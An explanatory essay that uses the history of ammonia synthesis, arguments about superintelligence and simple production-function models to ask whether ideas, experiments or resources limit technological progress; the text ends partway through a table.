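# Is idea generation the bottleneck to technological progress, or is it experimentation and resource acquisition?

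## What ideas, experiments and resources each contribute

Technological progress is the development of new materials, machines, medicines and processes, and of cheaper or better versions of existing ones. It draws on three inputs. Idea generation is thinking up a candidate design, explanation or method to try. Experimentation is trying the candidate to see what happens. Resource acquisition is obtaining the money, materials, equipment, energy and skilled labour that testing and building need. People who study invention disagree about which of these holds progress back, and so about how much a far better reasoner, human or artificial, would speed it up.

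The industrial synthesis of ammonia, developed in Germany between about 1900 and 1913, needed ideas, experiments and resources, and the people involved left good records of dates and quantities.

### The case of ammonia

Ammonia, a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, is the starting point for most nitrogen fertiliser and many explosives. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022), a history of the discovery of ammonia synthesis, describes how European agriculture around 1900 depended for its nitrogen on saltpetre from Chile and a by-product of coking coal, even though air is mostly nitrogen. Both stocks were finite, and a country at war could suddenly lose the Chilean supply.

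The reaction is simple on paper, with one molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen giving two of ammonia. At room temperature the balance favours ammonia almost completely, but the gases don't react because the bond inside the nitrogen molecule is too strong. Heat overcomes that barrier but also shifts the balance back towards the separate gases. Pressure shifts it towards ammonia again, since four molecules of gas become two and take up half the space. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being part of the product, lets the reaction run at a lower temperature. A working process therefore needs a temperature, a pressure and a catalyst that suit one another.

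The outline of this recipe predates Fritz Haber, who gets the credit for it. Johnson finds its elements in a patent application that the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wrote in 1900. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, Henry Le Chatelier was the first to suggest the high-pressure route, but he gave up after a large explosion in his laboratory. From 1905 on, Haber added measurements guided by theory. He determined how much ammonia the gases yield at equilibrium, defended his figures against the rival chemist Walther Nernst, and repeated the work under pressure with the engineer Robert Le Rossignol. Johnson thinks some theory was indispensable, because trial and error alone had failed, and even a lucky success would not have shown anyone how to reach conditions fit for a factory. But Haber did not need the complete theory. His approximations were good enough, even though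 they held only near the temperature at which he had measured.

In March 1909 Haber found that finely powdered osmium, a rare metal used in light bulbs, was a very good catalyst for making ammonia. At 175 atmospheres, the gas leaving his reactor contained 8% ammonia (Catalysis Society of Japan, 2023). The chemical company BASF had signed contracts with him the year before, but it still doubted that any plant could withstand such heat and pressure. Carl Bosch, the BASF engineer who later led the scaling-up, reportedly told the management that he knew what the steel industry could do and that the company should take the risk. Haber and Le Rossignol demonstrated their apparatus on 2 July 1909. A faulty bolt delayed them so long that Bosch left, but his colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw the first drops of ammonia.

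That demonstration required years of measurement and a good deal of outside money, though it is usually called "the idea". The idea itself can be stated in one sentence: circulate the gases under high pressure over a strong catalyst and draw off the ammonia. Haber had written to a BASF board member in January 1908 that he was turning to industry because public funds alone could not pay for the apparatus.

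Osmium was unsuitable for industrial use. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Bosch estimated the world's stock at a few kilograms, and the powder turned to vapour on contact with air. Uranium, Haber's other good catalyst, was expensive and spoiled on contact with oxygen or water. Mittasch's laboratory looked for a substitute, and according to Johnson, the chemists could find one only by making each possible catalyst and testing it. BASF ran 24 small converters day and night for years, and Bosch counted some 20,000 separate tests.

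Mittasch had a mixed catalyst about as good as osmium by January 1910, six months after the demonstration. Johnson says the laboratory tested 50 to 100 materials a week, so it could have run at most about 2,600 of the 20,000 tests in that time. Most of the 20,000 were presumably done to make a good catalyst cheaper, tougher and longer-lasting, and to confirm that no better one could be found.

The search also overturned a sensible belief held by both Haber and Mittasch, who had insisted on pure substances. In 1910 Haber wrote to BASF that iron, which he had tried hundreds of times in pure form, worked now that it was impure. The winning recipe was porous iron with added alumina and alkali. Bosch recalled that his staff quite early formed a roughly correct picture of why such mixtures work, and that it helped them. The proper explanation took many more years, and parts of it are recent. Fritz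 Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports new progress in working out how the components of the industrial catalyst interact.

The reactor was harder to develop than the catalyst. Industry had no model to copy, because the only established high-pressure technique, the liquefaction of air, used soft-soldered copper vessels that could not have withstood 600 °C. BASF's small test converters ran without special difficulty because the surrounding air kept their outer walls cool. When Bosch's team built larger tubes in 1910 and heated them from outside, two burst after 80 hours each. Running the small converters was a partial test, which is a trial of a component, scale model or simplified version. The fault appeared only as the team moved towards a full-system test, which is a trial of the complete device under the conditions it will meet in use.

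Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, examined the burst steel under a microscope and found that hydrogen had seeped into the wall and stripped out the carbon that gave the steel its strength. No available metal kept the hydrogen out, so he designed a wall in two parts. A thin lining of soft steel held the gas, and a strong jacket around it had small holes that let the seeping hydrogen escape before it did harm. A converter built this way ran in March 1911. The lined converter is a piece of equipment, and so a resource, but it is also an idea that a failed experiment prompted. Real projects mix ideas, experiments and resources at every step, so assigning a whole stage to one of them is a simplification.

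The first ammonia plant, at Oppau near Ludwigshafen, began operating in 1913, five years after BASF's team started work, according to BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant*. Palmær (1931) called going from Haber's science to economic production a "tremendous step" when he presented Bosch's Nobel Prize (*Award ceremony speech*).

### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input that would speed up progress the most if it increased while the others stayed fixed. We can identify it by estimating how much faster progress would go if we doubled each input alone.

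An input can be necessary without being the bottleneck. Ammonia plants need nitrogen, but they take it from the air, which BASF notes is free, and having twice as much air would make no difference. The largest expense isn't necessarily the bottleneck either, because a firm can spend most of its budget on something and still gain little from having more of it.

The bottleneck in developing synthetic ammonia changed over time. In 1900, twice as many laboratory furnaces would have helped little, because nobody knew how much ammonia to expect at a given temperature and pressure. By the autumn of 1909, Mittasch had more candidate catalysts than he could test, and a second bank of converters might have nearly halved the search. In 1910 the catalyst was good but the tubes were bursting, so more catalyst trials would have brought the factory no closer. After 1913 BASF had a working design, and output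 depended on how much plant anyone would pay for. The war increased that amount by cutting Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and giant works followed at Leuna. These counterfactual judgements cannot be tested by rerunning events, and the same weakness affects every historical case.

Removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Once BASF had a replacement for osmium, the steel failed. Once the lining protected the steel from hydrogen, the outside heating buckled the jackets, and Bosch describes a series of heavy explosions before his team moved the heating inside. The compressors then available ran for half a day at most before they had to stop, and a stoppage anywhere upset the whole plant for hours. Bosch shortened this chain of problems by working on the gas supply, the catalysts and the apparatus at the same time, but he could not eliminate it. The doubling test is therefore informative only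 about modest changes, because an input that is the bottleneck today may stop being one long before it has grown a hundredfold.

What each input contributes also differs by field. A mathematician needs little equipment, and more of it would rarely produce a proof. A company testing a medicine has to wait while patients' bodies respond. Chip-making needs enormous sums and also practical skill, which money does not buy quickly. Wang, in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, divides technology into tools, written instructions and "process knowledge", also called tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. He notes that the leading chip makers each invest upwards of $10 billion a year, but that a newcomer with the same tools and detailed instructions would probably do the work badly. Tacit knowledge does not fit neatly into one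 of the three inputs, because it counts as a resource once a workforce has it, but the workforce gets it through trials and production.

### Three meanings of "smarter"

People who ask what a smarter reasoner would do for technology may mean any of three changes, which have different effects.

A reasoner that thinks faster reaches the same conclusions sooner, which helps to the extent that thinking takes up the time. If Mittasch had thought a hundred times as fast, he would have planned the next week's trials in minutes and then waited out the week, because a catalyst's stability shows only in a long trial.

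A reasoner can exist in many copies. A thousand copies of Mittasch could have read every journal and worked on catalysts, compressors, gas purification and instruments at the same time. BASF approximated this by hiring, and Bosch believed that so many people had probably never worked on a single problem before. But the copies would still need converters to run trials, and identical copies would share the same mistakes. If one trusted pure iron as a catalyst, they would all test it.

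A reasoner can also draw better conclusions from the same data. A chemist with this ability might have looked at hundreds of failures with pure iron and suspected that the purity was the problem, or foreseen what hot hydrogen does to steel before the first tube burst. Better inference reduces the number of trials a project needs, but it is limited by what the data contain. It is hard to settle even now whether the records of 1909 held enough to point to alumina and alkali.

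By BASF's figures, 20,000 tests at 100 a week take 200 weeks. Faster thinking shortens the pauses between tests but does not reduce the 200 weeks, and neither do extra copies of the software unless they obtain more converters. A reasoner who needs only a quarter of the tests would finish in 50 weeks, as would an ordinary one with four times as many converters. In a search like this, better inference and more equipment can therefore substitute for each other, but speed cannot substitute for either. Software that is fast and easy to copy may still infer no better than a person.

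### Four answers

Some people think that the facts and parts needed for many inventions already exist, but that the reasoning needed to see what follows from them is scarce. If they are right, a much better reasoner would speed up progress enormously, with little new data.

Others hold that experiments are the bottleneck. In their view, there are many plausible ideas, but the world is too complicated for anyone to tell which are good without trying them, so even a better reasoner would soon have to wait for experimental results.

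A third group argues that resources are the bottleneck, because even good, tested ideas go unused until somebody assembles the capital, facilities, energy and skilled people to carry them out. On this view, technology progresses only as fast as a society can gather and build those things.

The remaining answer is that ideas, experiments and resources limit one another. Adding more of any one helps at first, then less and less until the others increase too. The benefit of better reasoning depends on how far it can replace experiments and resources, which may vary by field.

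### What different kinds of evidence can show

Arguments from first principles can establish what is possible and reveal a premise that one side has assumed without noticing, but they can't show how large an effect is. Formal models can, once someone supplies a number for how easily one input replaces another, and most of the uncertainty is then in that number.

Engineering projects with few chances to test provide more direct evidence. Builders of nuclear weapons, aircraft and spacecraft sometimes had to get a complete device right on the first or second attempt, and their results show how much designers can work out from calculation and partial tests. Many of these projects also had vast budgets, so they are weak evidence about what reasoning can do when money is short. Statistics across many technologies correct for the bias of choosing famous cases. They can show, for instance, how regularly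 costs fall as output grows, but ideas, experiments and resources usually increase together, and the statistics alone can't separate their effects.

In controlled experiments, researchers separate these contributions by changing one thing, such as how well people understand a device or who thinks up the ideas, and holding the rest constant. However, the tasks are small and the trials short. Medicine and materials science offer something like a natural experiment on a larger scale, because computers have multiplied the number of candidate drugs and materials while much of the testing still takes place in laboratories and clinics. The record of AI systems in research bears most directly on the question, because the reasoner itself changes. But that record is only a few years old, and much of it comes from mathematics and software, where checking an answer takes few resources.

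## Arguments about whether better reasoning can replace experiments

A chemist who learned more from each failed trial would have found BASF's catalyst in fewer trials. Several writers have argued from first principles about how many experiments a far better reasoner could do without. They usually have in mind a "superintelligence", an AI system that reasons far better than any person. Their essays contain thought experiments, analogies and some physics, but very little measurement. They are most useful for finding the premises on which the two sides differ.

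### The case that existing data are under-used

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), to argue that better reasoning can replace experiments. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars start changing brightness, one per second, some getting much brighter and others much dimmer. People record the changes as a string of bits. Within hours they notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the next and that the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, which suggests a grid. The changes stop after about seven weeks, leaving a grid of about 4.2 million bits. From the way neighbouring groups vary, physicists work out that it could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and from a handful of them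 the physicists infer much of the physics of the senders' universe without running any experiments there.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He accepts that finite data can support only a limited number of conclusions, but he thinks people badly underestimate that number. One extra bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 20 well-chosen bits would reduce a million equally likely hypotheses to one, but scientists take far more than 20 measurements to choose among a handful of theories.

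A story can't be evidence for this, since its author decided what the grids would contain. The plot is also less one-sided than the moral, because even a planet of geniuses needs some new data, though very little. After the first grid, they are left with two theories, the five-dimensional one and a rival in which a simple rule updates each cell from its neighbours. They work for years without being able to decide between them, and can do so only after seeing the first 128 bits of the second grid. The third grid forces a major revision of the equations.

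In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give a more practical version of the argument. They first concede that a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no car can cut it below an hour.

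They think, however, that good reasoning also shortens the wait. Earlier observations may already contain the answer. A quick test may be as reliable as a slow one, or many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel may together give a reliable result. A reasoner can also combine several tests and separate the results afterwards.

Combining samples can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one of 128 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 127 tests, but seven are enough if each uses a well-chosen mixture of half the samples, and all seven can run at once. This works only if the samples don't affect one another. The ingredients in BASF's catalysts did, since iron worked because of the alumina and alkali in it. Researchers can work out some of these effects with more thought, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ingredients,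 so at some point the data from a few mixed tests will fit too many explanations.

Some of the suggestions involve new tools. Instead of having a laboratory make many drugs one after another, an AI system might use a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or one that takes instructions by radio. Such bacteria would first have to be developed, which would presumably take experiments too.

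The remaining suggestion is to build something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which they say carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. Covering both possibilities is easy when there are only two and they affect only a clock. A design with ten independent uncertainties, each with two possibilities, has 1,024 combinations to cover, and a designer will usually want to run experiments to rule some of them out.

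They also point out that software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt costs almost nothing, while engineers who build space probes think for much longer beforehand and pack each probe with instruments that they can redirect from the ground. People evidently can replace some tests with thought when tests become expensive, though this comparison doesn't show how much thought it takes to replace a test.

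### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity results from mass curving space and time. Einstein completed it in November 1915. In May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light by about as much as he had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that waiting for this test did not delay any real progress, because the theory had already passed one. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (just over a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. Scientists gave this less weight because they had known about Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the practice of discounting evidence that was already known as a crutch for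 people who are prone to fit their theories to answers they already have.

I think this is right about 1915, but their dates are odd.

They give the wait as eight years, which fits a start in 1911 rather than 1915, when Einstein finished the theory. In 1911 he published an earlier calculation of the bending that gave half the later value. He corrected it by reasoning, with no eclipse results to guide him, which supports the case for reasoning. But anyone who trusted Einstein's argument in 1911 without waiting for a test would have believed the wrong number.

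Finding the Mercury anomaly also took a long record of telescope observations. Einstein needed little new data because astronomers had already made them. The example shows that a reasoner can learn a great deal from other people's measurements, but it is no evidence that the measurements were unnecessary.

### The case for experiments and resources

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster thinker can't speed up a cell's metabolism. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic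 particles without a collider. That is too strong, since they would surely find something in the old collider data. Kelly does expect AI to accelerate science, perhaps significantly, but he disagrees with people who expect the results within days.

In the scenario Kelly was mocking, an AI system solves protein folding (working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) in a few hours, orders some proteins by email and assembles them into tiny machines. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 did learn to predict the shapes of many proteins. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) defends the need for experiments. It grants that engineers can often get a new circuit board right first time, because they know exactly how each chip behaves, but argues that nobody has such well-studied parts for molecular machines. Yudkowsky drew on AlphaFold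 2's success in a comment on the essay, replying that the same style of argument would have ruled out a solution to protein folding in 2008, even by a superintelligence.

AlphaFold's success supports a fair criticism of the sceptics' judgement about which problems are hard. However, AlphaFold learned from a database of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades filling. Its success is good evidence that people were under-using existing data, but it isn't evidence that a reasoner could have succeeded without that data.

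In *Contra EY* (2022), Sokolsky predicts that an AI system would need at least 30 years before robots could free it from dependence on human labour. He bases this on how long earlier technologies took. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but it could rely on decades of aircraft engineering. Technologies with little earlier work to draw on took much longer. Sokolsky counts 63 years from an early working submarine to the first that sank a warship, 36 years from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and at least 30 years for light-emitting diodes to become useful for commercial lighting.

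His dates don't support such a firm number. During those decades inventors were also short of money, customers and good ideas, and for long stretches few people were working on the problem. The dates show how long people took, but a much better reasoner might have taken less time, and we don't know how much less.

Sokolsky is more convincing about production. Even a pencil needs timber, graphite, lacquer, metal and rubber, each with its own machines and transport. He also quotes an engineer who says that highly automated factories make one particular set of products and that people must physically alter them to make another. A new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that already has the right machines. The engineer can imagine a superintelligence shortening this time, but wonders whether it would fall to 10 weeks or to one. Either way, somebody would first have to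 design, build and install faster machines.

A more radical position is that reason was never the main limit. On this view, many people try many things, a few happen to try the right one, and afterwards everyone says they succeeded because they were smarter. Experts in most fields ask for more and better laboratories, while clever graduate students are easy to find. The point about hindsight is serious, because we rarely hear from the people who reasoned just as well and were wrong. But luck can't fully explain success when there are many possibilities to search. BASF knew from Haber's measurements roughly which temperatures and pressures could work, and without them the company could have tested good catalysts under conditions where they were bound to fail.

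Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), agrees that intelligence is not the binding constraint, although he is writing about economic growth more than invention. He describes product design as a long cycle of trying, failing and modifying, and claims that no superintelligence will ever simulate material objects well enough to replace it. Taken literally, this overlooks a lot of ordinary engineering. A passage by the engineer Eric Drexler, which a commenter quotes under the nanobots essay, describes the usual compromise between calculation and testing. Engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel, or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculate it from the laws of physics. They then use the result in the calculations for a whole bridge, which saves them many expensive tests on bridges.

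In Fukuyama's other example, which has little to do with experiments, cities in poor countries often lack clean water even though engineers know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, and in some places armed gangs profit from reselling water. A machine that reasons better might find a bargain acceptable to all of them, but Fukuyama doubts that it could make them agree.

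### General relativity from a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though ["perhaps not the dominant" one](). People have argued about this sentence in particular.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

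Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal that it is a solid object in three dimensions, because the marks near its centre shift more than those at its edge. Three frames also give a single value for its acceleration, (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/t², where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's heights and t is the time between frames. At least four frames are needed to begin to show whether the acceleration is constant. After about twenty, each new frame adds almost no information.

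Newton's law of gravity is a much broader claim, that all masses attract one another with a force that falls with the square of the distance. You can't see this in the video, because two falling apples don't visibly approach each other. At 100 grams each and half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a division error, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To detect the attraction between objects in a room, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

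Other explanations also fit the film. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. The reasoner would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies off camera to prefer Newton's account.

Defenders of the claim answer that very few theories are both short and consistent with what the camera records. They have in mind Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of inference that considers every possible computer program as a theory of the data. It gives a program L bits long a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, which favours short programs, and then discards programs that predict the data wrongly. One defender guesses that general relativity might fit into a program of less than 10,000 bits. A few images contain millions of bits, which would seem to be plenty of data to single out the theory.

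The trouble is that most of those bits have no bearing on the choice. For general relativity (G) and Newton's theory (N), given data D, the method compares

P(G | D) / P(N | D) = 2^(L_N − L_G) × P(D | G) / P(D | N).

If both theories predict the same pixels, the last fraction equals one, and the comparison depends only on the lengths of the two programs. Suppose general relativity takes 1,000 bits more to write down. It then starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the other theory, and a longer film doesn't change that ratio. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's own account of the limits, in which a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

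Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction to the Newtonian prediction is of the order of GM/rc², where G is here the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass, r its radius and c the speed of light. This is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one part in a billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. The correction to that distance is smaller than an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, it shifts the apple by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of a pixel.

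Averaging over many films would not make the inference work, because errors from air and lens don't all cancel. A more basic problem is that the reasoner doesn't know the strength of gravity in advance. Raising the camera and apple by about two millimetres changes that strength by as much as the relativistic correction does, so any tiny discrepancy would look like a slightly different height.

So ordinary footage of an apple can't give any reasoner, however intelligent, grounds to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. Yudkowsky's claim could still be true if "invent" means only writing the theory down among many others. Mathematicians, for example, worked out curved geometries before physicists had a use for them. But titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the right equations, and that what matters is whether the reasoner knows enough to act on them.

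The same tiny effect is easy to see with suitable instruments. Gravity makes a clock on a navigation satellite gain about 45 millionths of a second a day over one on the ground. That is a difference of about five parts in ten billion, which an atomic clock can show within a day. Yudkowsky and Soares mention satellite clocks as a fast way to test Einstein's theory, but the test is fast only for a civilisation that already has rockets and atomic clocks.

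The apple example has little bearing on a reasoner that has read the scientific literature. Such a reasoner can look up general relativity and the evidence for it, including Mercury's orbit, the eclipse photographs and the satellite clocks, and it already has all the physics that ordinary engineering requires. titotal agrees that no real AI system would be as badly informed as the one with the webcam. For a well-read reasoner, the open question is how many useful conclusions follow from published results that nobody has yet combined.

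### Three obstacles to replacing tests by thought

A reasoner that knows the laws of physics might try to simulate its designs instead of building them. This can fail if data is missing, the calculations take too much computing power, or the starting conditions are unknown. Intelligence helps with some of these problems more than others.

**Missing data.** In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a rocket. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmer must decide what to leave out. If the programmer leaves out the way fuel sloshes in a tank, the simulated rocket will fly perfectly, but the real one may veer off course. A programmer who knew about the sloshing could include it, but could also have designed the tank to prevent it. The dangerous faults are therefore the ones that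 neither the designer nor the programmer has thought of.

Lee's other example is Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. By 2021 its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. The real miles allowed the company to check and improve the simulator. When Lee wrote, the cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble following directions from police officers, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. Waymo has kept developing its cars since then, so the example is weak evidence of a lasting limit, but it is better evidence that a good simulator depends on many real-world observations.

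A better reasoner would think of more possible faults, including sloshing fuel, which can be predicted from known physics. It would also choose more informative tests and learn more from each. But it can't infer a fact that leaves no trace in the data it has.

**Calculations too large to run.** Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal of table salt, but they can't realistically solve it exactly. The smallest repeating unit of salt has 28 electrons, each with three coordinates, and a full description needs a number for every combination of those coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into just ten steps gives 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

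Physicists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones take more computing time. In one common method, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and in a more accurate one it grows with the fourth power. Going from 100 electrons to 1,000 would lengthen a one-minute calculation with the faster method to about 17 hours, and a 100-minute calculation with the more accurate method to nearly two years. The faster method often gets the band gap (the energy property that makes a material a semiconductor) wrong by a factor of two, and even the more accurate one can be off by several per cent.

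Intelligence can help more with this obstacle than with the others. A better reasoner may find a better approximation, as people regularly do, and can check it against measurements already in the literature. It can also choose an easier problem, since a designer has to predict only the proteins in the design, not every possible protein. In the exchange about nanobots, Yudkowsky says he had only ever counted on a superintelligence solving proteins chosen because they fold especially predictably. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues more generally that AI won't necessarily be weak just because a problem is hard to compute, since that inference ignores extra computing power and the large returns that a small advantage can bring. Still, there is no mathematical guarantee that every problem has a good shortcut, and nobody can say beforehand which ones do.

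**Unknown starting conditions.** Even a perfect simulator needs accurate data about the starting state. Lee imagines China trying to plan an invasion of Taiwan by simulation. The outcome would depend on how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, on weapons China may not know about, and on the morale of soldiers on both sides. Nobody can deduce these facts from first principles. Similarly, physics can predict how pure silicon conducts electricity, but a particular block contains impurities that someone has to measure.

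In some systems, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting state also grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week, because the error grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days. More intelligence without better instruments would extend it even less.

Reasoning alone helps least with this obstacle, but designers can often avoid it. Engineers build bridges stronger than the calculations require, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. This approach works for a device whose surroundings vary within known limits, but much less well for an invasion, or for a drug whose effects vary between patients for unknown reasons.

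### Amodei's intermediate view

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tries to estimate the combined effect of these considerations. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system more capable than the best human experts, and asks how much a given task would gain from the additional intelligence. An economist might similarly ask how much an air force gains from additional pilots when it may be short of planes. Amodei rejects both the view that such a system would transform the world within days and the view that it would add little because data or society limit progress.

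He names five things that can limit the gain: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints that come from people, and the laws of physics. He thinks only the laws of physics are absolute. The other limits are strict at first, but intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around them, for example by developing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals.

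Amodei guesses that such AI could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. His guess depends on his view that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring living systems or intervening in them. He believes that more talent could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold.

A small number of researchers make most major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial sequences called CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realise they could be repurposed for editing genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so a lack of money apparently wasn't what delayed the discoveries. Many of the discoveries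 also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

Each of these observations has another possible explanation. Researchers who succeed once get better laboratories and students, which would help them succeed again even if they were no more skilled than others. Biologists spent part of the 25 years finding out by experiment what CRISPR does in bacteria, so they were not simply waiting for someone to have the idea. Small projects that succeeded are easier to remember than those that failed for lack of equipment, because nobody keeps a list of the failures. Amodei has worked in biology and his reasons deserve some weight, but he presents the figure as a guess, and the tenfold increase is more an input to his estimate than a result of it.

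Amodei thinks the speed-up would not be larger because a minimum number of experiments have to be done one after another, since they teach things that nobody could deduce. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in 10 is the same hundredfold speed-up. If a line of research needs ten rounds of six months each, it takes five years, whether a laboratory pursues one such line or a thousand. A better reasoner helps by reducing the number of rounds or finding a quicker experiment, and Amodei expects some of both.

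Some critics find the estimate too fast and others too slow. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress because he thinks human imperfections and existing institutions and laws are tighter constraints than Amodei does. Readers who discussed Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong mostly thought him too cautious. One complained that he seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stop improving once it is somewhat smarter than the best people. Amodei had already written in a footnote that AI would keep improving but that other factors would limit the effect. Another reader doubted that anyone could be confident of this until civilisation had put many times more thought into the bottlenecks than it ever has. A third suggested that human-like robots could speed up laboratory work at least tenfold. Robots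 would relieve a shortage of skilled laboratory workers, but they would not shorten an experiment on ageing in mice, because the researchers would still have to wait for the mice to age.

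## Formal models of research and search

Amodei's estimate depends on how much extra thinking helps when experiments stay slow. Economists and philosophers have modelled this mathematically, and their estimates of the benefit range from a few per cent to unlimited. Much of the difference comes from a single parameter that nobody has measured well.

### Steps in series

The simplest model treats a project as a chain of steps, each of which must finish before the next can start. Suppose thinking takes a share s of the total time and everything else takes 1 − s. Thinking k times as fast cuts the total time to s/k + (1 − s) of the original. As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, so the project can never go more than 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before.

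A ten-month project might consist of six months of thinking and four of waiting for results. A reasoner ten times as fast would finish it in 4.6 months, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. A reasoner a thousand times as fast would still need slightly more than four months, and the speed-up can't exceed 2.5 times however fast the reasoner. Faster thinking alone can give a tenfold speed-up only if thinking originally took at least nine tenths of the time. The same formula applies to the shopping trip by horse and by car, with s equal to two thirds.

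In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue against the idea that AI systems could improve themselves at an explosive rate. He writes that if nine tenths of the processes in an algorithm speed up and the others don't, the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast.

The four months of waiting are fixed in the formula. A reasoner who needed only half as many experiments might cut the wait to two months, which would raise the limit from 2.5 to 5. To account for this, a model has to let reasoning replace experiments.

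### How far reasoning can replace experiments

Economists usually describe replacement between two inputs with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a L^r + (1 − a) K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of progress, L the amount of reasoning and K the amount of experimentation, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is roughly reasoning's share of the cost, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that if experiments become 1% cheaper relative to reasoning, researchers will use about 2% more experiments per unit of reasoning.

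If K stays at 1 and r is negative, L^r shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, leaving only the second term. The pace of progress then approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/r). With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2 for r = −1 and 0.5^(−5) = 32 for r = −0.2. The ceiling is proportional to K, so twice as many experiments would double it.

The formula is undefined at r = 0, but its limit as r approaches 0 is Y = L^a × K^(1 − a). In that limit, more reasoning can raise the pace without a ceiling, even if experiments stay fixed. With a = 0.5, a hundred times as much reasoning gives ten times the pace. When r is positive, the term a L^r also grows without limit, so enough reasoning could produce any pace without experiments.

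The table shows the pace of progress when reasoning increases and experiments stay fixed, with a = 0.5.

| r | Elasticity | Reasoning × 2 | × 10 | × 1,000 | × 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 3.6 | 96 | 5,033 | none |

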